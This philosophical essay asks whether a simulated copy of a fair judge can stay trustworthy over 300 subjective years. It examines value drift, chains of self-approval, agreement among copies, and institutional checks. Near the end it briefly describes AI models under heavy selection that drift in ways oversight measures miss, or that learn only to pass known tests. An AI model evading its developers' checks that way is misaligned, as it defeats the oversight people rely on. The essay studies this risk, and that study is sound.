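A translator is in a similar position if she moves from translating French to deciphering a script that nobody alive can read. Bilingual readers can confirm that her French translations are accurate, which is good evidence that she is careful and honest. It is weaker evidence that she has read the script correctly, because deciphering it may take abilities that translating French never tested. Her honesty would still be valuable, since she would probably admit it if she were guessing.

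Suppose the late stage decides all 40 test cases fairly, then recommends something that the whole panel finds wrong. Its success on the test cases shows that it can do what the panel can already do. The panel may be rejecting a correction, as admirers of the judge copied in 1750 might have done, or the imitation's values may have gone wrong in a way that the test cases didn't reveal. The panel can examine the imitation's reasons and may find a factual mistake or an argument that changes their minds. But if they find neither, they can't determine from the 40 cases or Alice's record which of the two has happened.

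## Can a chain of small trusted steps carry trust across centuries?

The panel knows very little about a mind that has been thinking for 300 years, but the imitation at year 299 would know it extremely well. The two stages share nearly all their beliefs and habits, and the earlier one can follow arguments that an outsider might need years to learn. The panel might therefore come to trust the imitation at year 300 one step at a time, with each stage vouching for the next.

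Engineers could turn this into a procedure. At the end of every subjective year, they would start the copy they had saved a year earlier, let it read the new log entries, and have it question its successor. The run would continue only if the earlier stage approved. People who trust Alice at fifty already trust her to judge character, since deciding whom to believe was a large part of her job. If she approves of the stage at year 1, they have reason to trust that stage, including its opinion of the stage at year 2, and so on through 300 approvals, until they have the report.

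On Parfit's account, similar reasoning makes the thinker at year 300 the same person as Alice. The chain of approvals is also attractive because nobody in it has to judge a mind much unlike their own. Anyone who distrusts the last stage has to explain which approval went wrong, even though each looks sound on its own.

### A small risk, taken 300 times

Identity passes down a chain undiminished, but confidence shrinks along the way, because every approval could be mistaken. Suppose each yearly step has a 99% chance of keeping what made Alice trustworthy, whatever happened in other years, and that a run never regains it after losing it. Then

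share of runs that still have it after *t* years = 0.99^*t*.

| Chance that a yearly step keeps it | After 10 years | After 100 years | After 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

If each yearly step has a 99% chance of preserving Alice's fairness, only about 5% of runs would still have it after 300 years, though few people would hesitate to approve a successor who was 99% certain to be as fair as they are. For a 90% chance at year 300, each step would have to succeed about 99.965% of the time, and the operators could hardly tell whether the steps were that reliable. Ten years without a failure in one run would be almost as likely at a yearly success rate of 99% as at 99.9%.

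The calculation assumes that every run faces the same risk every year. Suppose instead that Alice's fairness is either permanent or fragile, and that nobody knows which, so the chances are even. Fragile fairness has a 2% chance of failing each year. The first step still has a 99% chance of succeeding, but the chance that her fairness lasts 300 years is now 50%.

### Values that turn by one degree a year

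The chain can also fail when every stage judges its successor correctly, because closeness in values, like strong connectedness, isn't transitive. We can picture Alice's values as an arrow on a sheet of paper, with each stage approving any successor whose arrow points within five degrees of its own. If the arrow turns by one degree a year, every stage approves its successor, but after 90 years the arrow is at right angles to Alice's, and after 180 years it points the opposite way.

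By year 300 the arrow would have turned most of the way around, to 60 degrees from where it started. This return toward the start is an artifact of drawing values on a flat sheet, so it isn't a reason to wait for the original values to come back.

The arrow has to keep turning the same way for this to happen. If it were equally likely to turn left or right each year, it would typically be only about 17 degrees from Alice's after 300 years. Anyone who predicts a reversal therefore needs to explain what pushes the values in one direction. *Living on a Slippery Slope* makes a similar demand of slippery-slope arguments in general, listing among their premises that the first step will probably lead to the bad outcome through a series of small, analogous steps.

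One possible push comes from people's tendency to pick whichever option looks moderate. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh gives an example in *The Attitude-Altering Slippery Slope*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy. A total ban on handguns looks like a large step in a country that bans none. Once the country has banned small, cheap handguns, people may start to discuss banning all firearms, and the total handgun ban becomes the middle position. Similarly, Alice's imitation might decide that courts should not imprison anyone under 18. Its next debate might be about whether the minimum age should be 18, 21 or 25, and 21 would now seem moderate.

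Small steps can also add up to a large change when each one weakens the value that would stop the next. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* describes an offer to Gandhi of a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. He could give the money to charity, and a man with 99% of Gandhi's reluctance is unlikely to hurt anybody, so he accepts. The original Gandhi might want to stop after five pills, but the man who decides about the sixth has only 95% of his reluctance, and another five seem harmless to him. If every version of him reasons this way, he keeps taking pills until he becomes a killer.

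Stuart Armstrong described a version of this problem in 2013 in which every change looks like an improvement. Armstrong 1, his starting self, wants to care more about other people. Armstrong 2 cares about all humans perfectly and decides to care more about animals, and Armstrong 3 wonders why humans should count for more than animals. Armstrong explained in the comments that Armstrong 7 values objects and dislikes their destruction. He concluded that he had no reason to trust his extrapolated volition, meaning what he would want at the end of such a process.

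The usual remedy is to compare each stage with a fixed standard instead of with the stage before it. Gandhi could ask a friend to destroy his most valuable possessions if he takes a sixth pill. Readers in the discussion *Mahatma Armstrong CEVed to death* suggested keeping Armstrong 1 so that he could hear the case for each revision, or allowing only two or three steps away from him. For Alice, the operators could show every stage to a saved copy of her at fifty. If the copy rejected any stage whose values were more than 30 degrees from her own, they would stop the turning arrow in year 31.

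She would also stop equally large changes for the better. The reader who suggested the limit of two or three steps gave the example of a committed racist, who would never accept a version of his values without the racism. MacAskill, a philosopher who writes about the long-term future, similarly warned in an interview with Wiblin (2026) that locking in today's best guesses risks making errors permanent before anyone can see them.

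### Solving a problem or changing one's values

In 2019 Armstrong returned to the subject to answer people who had told him that designing safe AI takes a great deal of thought anyway, so there could be nothing wrong with leaving that thought to a copy of oneself. He replied that "more thinking" can mean solving specific problems or changing one's own values. He thought it much safer to have ten copies of himself spend a subjective week each on ten theorems than to do whatever a copy would do after ten thousand years of thought about morality, because he thought the second plan was very likely to cause value drift.

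For cases in between, he suggested looking at how long the copy thinks, what kind of problem it has, and how much information it sends back. Alice's imitation does badly on at least the first two. Its question is a moral one, and nobody can check a moral conclusion the way mathematicians can check a proof they could never have found. The operators could limit the information sent back by asking for a yes or no answer, which would give a corrupted imitation fewer ways to do harm than a thousand pages would.

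Wei Dai, who also writes about AI safety, asked why anyone had to solve the problem in advance. Dai suggested that the copy could spend its first few years working out how to protect itself against value drift, then use the rest of the time safely.

This plan could be very effective in the simple chain. Suppose the imitation has a 99% chance each year of keeping Alice's fairness, and after five years of work it finds a method that raises that chance to 99.99%. Her fairness would then last to year 300 in about 92% of runs, compared with 5% if the chance stayed at 99%. If the imitation has only an even chance of finding such a method, and the old risk continues when it doesn't, the figure is about 49%.

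Armstrong doubted that it would find one. In the previous few years he had noticed problems with these schemes that other people hadn't expected, and he thought such a setup would have failed if one of those people had gone into it at that time. He barely trusted himself to do better. He expected to fail if he had only the resources inside the simulation to protect himself from value drift, though he thought social dynamics might work.

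Armstrong was also worried about isolation. Researchers today work in a variety of institutions and get criticism from colleagues and the wider world, which he thought grounds their morality. If someone proposed locking AI safety researchers in a house without the internet for ten years, everybody would see the flaws. People are more willing to accept the same idea when it involves a simulation, although that would probably be far more alienating. He wasn't sure how he would react if he knew that others could manipulate his emotions and how tired he felt.

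Wei Dai agreed that the social side was probably the hardest part, since a person who thought alone for even a few years would likely go mad. But he expected the real world to soon become alien enough to change people's values, so a well-designed virtual environment might be safer. If he is right, Alice's values would change even if she were kept out of a computer.

One reader described a friendlier setting, a virtual copy of a pleasant town for at least thirty people, ideally a few hundred, including many friends and family. The reader thought a few years there would be useful and unlikely to be dangerous, but agreed that thinking for much longer than a human lifetime would be dangerous. Alice thinks for 300 years, which is much longer than a human lifetime.

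### What agreement among copies would show

Another reader of Armstrong's post asked what the alternative was. Anyone who refuses to wait for long thought to finish has to act on less thought, which isn't obviously better than some value drift. The reader proposed running several copies of oneself with slightly different starting conditions, for periods of perhaps one week to ten thousand years. Before seeing any of their conclusions, the reader would want to know how much the copies agreed, and would worry less if they agreed closely.

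It makes sense for the operators to look at the agreement first, because they would then have to decide how much weight to give it before they knew whether they liked the answer. Different starting conditions would also help expose accidents, because if one copy of Alice became obsessed with a bad argument in year 12, the others might not. But they would all share any bias Alice had when the engineers scanned her.

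Suppose there is a 10% chance that Alice has a bias that would lead every copy to the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question. If she doesn't have it, each copy has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others. A single copy then has an 81% chance of being right. If the engineers run three copies and all three agree, there is an 87% chance that they are right. If they run ten and all ten agree, the chance falls to 76%.

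More agreement can mean a less reliable answer. Ten unbiased copies would all be right only 35% of the time, so they would usually disagree, while biased copies always agree. If one copy dissented from the other nine, the operators could rule out this bias, because it would have affected all ten. Real biases are unlikely to be so uniform, but operators should still ask whether the copies agree because of the evidence or because they share Alice's biases.

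Running copies for different lengths of time may be more useful than running more copies. If every copy's values turned by one degree a year in the same direction, a hundred copies at year 180 would agree with one another and be completely opposed to Alice. Copies that stopped after a week, 90 years and 180 years would disagree, so the operators could see when the change happened, though they would still have to decide whether it was a correction.

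Including other people would reduce the risk of a bias peculiar to Alice. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a similar proposal by Yudkowsky for an extremely advanced AI. The AI would do what existing humans would want if they knew more, thought faster and understood themselves better, to the extent that most of them would want the same things. Their agreement could still come from a prejudice that nearly everybody shares.

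It could also come from the process. A reader of Armstrong's 2013 post observed that if reflection leads to only a few endpoints, the process determines the result more than the starting values do. Suppose that imitations of Alice, of another fair judge and of a corrupt judge all gave the same report at year 300. They might all have found the truth, as three people who add up the same column of figures should get the same total. Or centuries of isolation might have affected all three in the same way. In either case, choosing Alice would have made no difference to the report.

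### Does reflection converge?

The comparison of copies is most useful if good reflection tends to bring minds together. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that it does so reliably. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they compare moral reflection to a walk that is at least partly random. People who start from the same spot are still near each other after 10 metres, but after 100 miles, slight differences in direction can leave them very far apart. If their directions differ by one degree, they are 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres and about 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles. On this view, people may broadly agree today only because they haven't reflected for long.

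People also agree about goods such as health and wealth because these are useful for almost any purpose. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect disagreement to grow once people can pursue their final aims directly. Two people who both believe that happiness is all that matters would still need to decide what happiness is, which experiences are best, and which kinds of brain or machine produce them most efficiently. When reflecting on these questions, one might also give more weight to her first intuitions and the other to simple principles.

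If there are no moral facts independent of what people value, MacAskill and Moorhouse see little reason for all these choices to converge. If there are such facts, people are more likely to reach the same beliefs, but the truth might seem so alien that they would not want to act on it, or would avoid learning it. A world without objective value looks more promising in a 2026 Forethought piece on handing decisions to AI. According to the piece, philosophically reflective AIs would then produce an upgraded version of human values instead of discovering something potentially alien.

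Copies of Alice would start out much more alike than any two people are, so they might agree for longer than the members of a society would. If they still diverged widely and gave incompatible reports, at most one report could be right, and the operators would know that the result had depended on small accidents. That would be a good reason not to rely on whichever copy they ran first.

### Change for good reasons

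A large change isn't always a loss. The EA Forum uses "value drift" for any change in the values of a person or community, including desirable changes such as becoming wiser. In a narrower sense, drift is change that earlier stages would not have endorsed, and change for good reasons should not count as drift.

Some cases are easy. The imitation might learn that witnesses recognise strangers less reliably than Alice believed, and give their evidence less weight. It might notice that she gave harsher sentences on Friday afternoons, and stop doing so. Both changes would serve an aim Alice already had, and she could check the reasoning in an afternoon. Harder cases involve what the imitation values for its own sake. One reader of Armstrong's 2013 post compared these cases to that of children who foresee that they will care more about work and less about play, and who treat growing up as a problem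 to solve.

In the same discussion, a reader proposed having the first and last versions of a person argue, and accepting the last version's values only if it convinced the first. Others asked how anyone would tell persuasion from hypnosis or clever manipulation. A later version might even think manipulation is an ethical way to talk to a simpler mind. Someone suggested allowing only written if-then statements with probabilities attached, but wasn't sure this would prevent brainwashing.

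A reader noted that a hundred heartwarming stories might make him care more about others, while a hundred stories of people behaving badly might make him care less. As another test, engineers could give two copies of Alice the same cases and arguments in different orders. If the copies ended up with different values, the reasons alone could not explain the difference. If they ended up with the same values, chance would be a less likely explanation for those values, although a persuasive fallacy could also pass the test.

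Some people would let the late stage settle the question. LessWrong's *Normative extrapolated volition* describes a view on which what is right is what our present way of making decisions would conclude if, for example, we knew more and had time to consider more arguments. An ideally extended Alice would then decide what Alice should value.

In an essay that Forethought cites, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that an idealised self has no such automatic authority. Someone first has to choose how to idealise the person, and Carlsmith finds a problem with each way of choosing. Complete knowledge of the facts does not settle which of two conflicting values should give way. The person's present preferences about the method may also conflict or be mistaken. Asking the idealised self to choose is circular, because a brainwashed person might approve of the brainwashing.

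Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with tiny mirrors that bounce light in complex patterns, for reasons he can't understand, and it tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He thinks he may treat such a being as an adviser and decide how far to follow it. He also allows that if nearly all his plausible idealised selves rejected something, pursuing it would probably be a mistake. Similarly, Alice could take the stage at year 300 seriously without having to adopt its values.

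His argument is about views on which only what someone would value makes a value correct. If there are moral truths, the late stage could be right about them, as a better mathematician could be right about mathematics. The operators would then need evidence of its expertise, and having once been Alice would not be evidence of that.

In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew discusses choices that are likely to change what someone values, such as whether to adopt a child. He proposes treating a person as a collective of selves, with the present self deciding for all of them. The present self must give some weight to future selves, because its choices affect them, and to past selves if it owes them gratitude for their sacrifices. Pettigrew leaves the exact weights open.

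The weights given to earlier and later selves can decide the outcome. Suppose Alice at fifty would rate publishing a certain report at 2 out of 10 and withholding it at 8, while the stage at year 240 rates publishing at 9 and withholding at 4. If they combine their ratings in a weighted average, publishing wins only if Alice's weight is below about 45%. If each year of life counted equally, her fifty years would get 17% of the weight, so the later selves' preference for publishing would win.

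Giving even a small weight to Alice's original values could limit how far the arrow turns. If each stage moved its values 5% of the way back towards Alice's every year, and the arrow then turned by one degree, it would settle about 20 degrees from hers. But every stage would have to keep up the practice, and respect for Alice's values is a value that could fade too. The practice would also limit good changes as much as bad ones.

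### How institutions outlast their members

People extend trust across centuries when they trust institutions. If judges serve for twenty years each, a 300-year-old court has replaced its members about fifteen times. Litigants still bring it their disputes, even though nobody alive knew its first judges.

Such a court follows statutes, published precedents and other rules that its present judges mostly didn't write and can't quietly change. Outsiders choose its new judges, whose characters the court didn't form. Higher courts can overturn its decisions, legislatures can change the law, and journalists can report misconduct.

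An isolated imitation can have rules, because Alice can leave written instructions and the log can preserve its precedents, but it has to interpret them alone. Nobody outside selects its stages either. The stage at year 201 is whatever the stage at year 200 turned into, with no other candidates considered. Yearly approval by the previous stage is a poor substitute for outside selection, like letting every judge appoint a slightly altered version of himself. The imitation also has no appeal court, legislature or press.

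Outside selection and checks are valuable largely because they allow repair. In the simple chain, a run that lost Alice's fairness never regained it. Suppose the yearly risk of losing it stays at 1%, but outsiders have a 10% chance each year of noticing the loss and correcting it. Then about 91% of runs would be fair at year 300, up from 5%. An isolated imitation would have trouble repairing itself, because the stage that needs to notice the loss no longer has Alice's sense of fairness.

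Institutions can drift too. Volokh's *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* mentions that creating a police department may lead to arming it, then to some officers being willing to shoot innocent civilians, and eventually to a police state. This has happened in some places, but people still accept police departments because they need them.

Outside selection may also become less effective with use. Redwood Research compares keeping an AI system aligned, meaning it does what its developers intend, to keeping a pot warm on a burner that eventually runs out of gas. If developers select too hard against particular signs of misalignment, models may drift in ways that the measures don't detect. Similarly, a panel that replaced every stage that failed a known test might end up with a stage that was only good at passing that test.

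Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* claims that artificial general intelligence would make it possible to preserve very detailed specifications of values and build long-lived institutions to pursue them. Such an institution might hold a record of Alice's values and check every stage against it for centuries. Unless someone could revise the record, the institution would hinder moral progress as much as a saved copy of her would.

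One reader of Armstrong's 2019 post suggested that humanity should do the ten thousand years of thinking itself, passing the task from one generation to the next. New people would keep joining and could criticise one another, but there would be nobody outside humanity to correct a mistake that everyone shared.

People who trust a very old court usually know nothing about its first judges. They trust it because of how it appoints and corrects its current ones. If engineers gave the imitation similar arrangements, people might have good reason to rely on it at year 300, but Alice's record would matter little more than the first judge's does.
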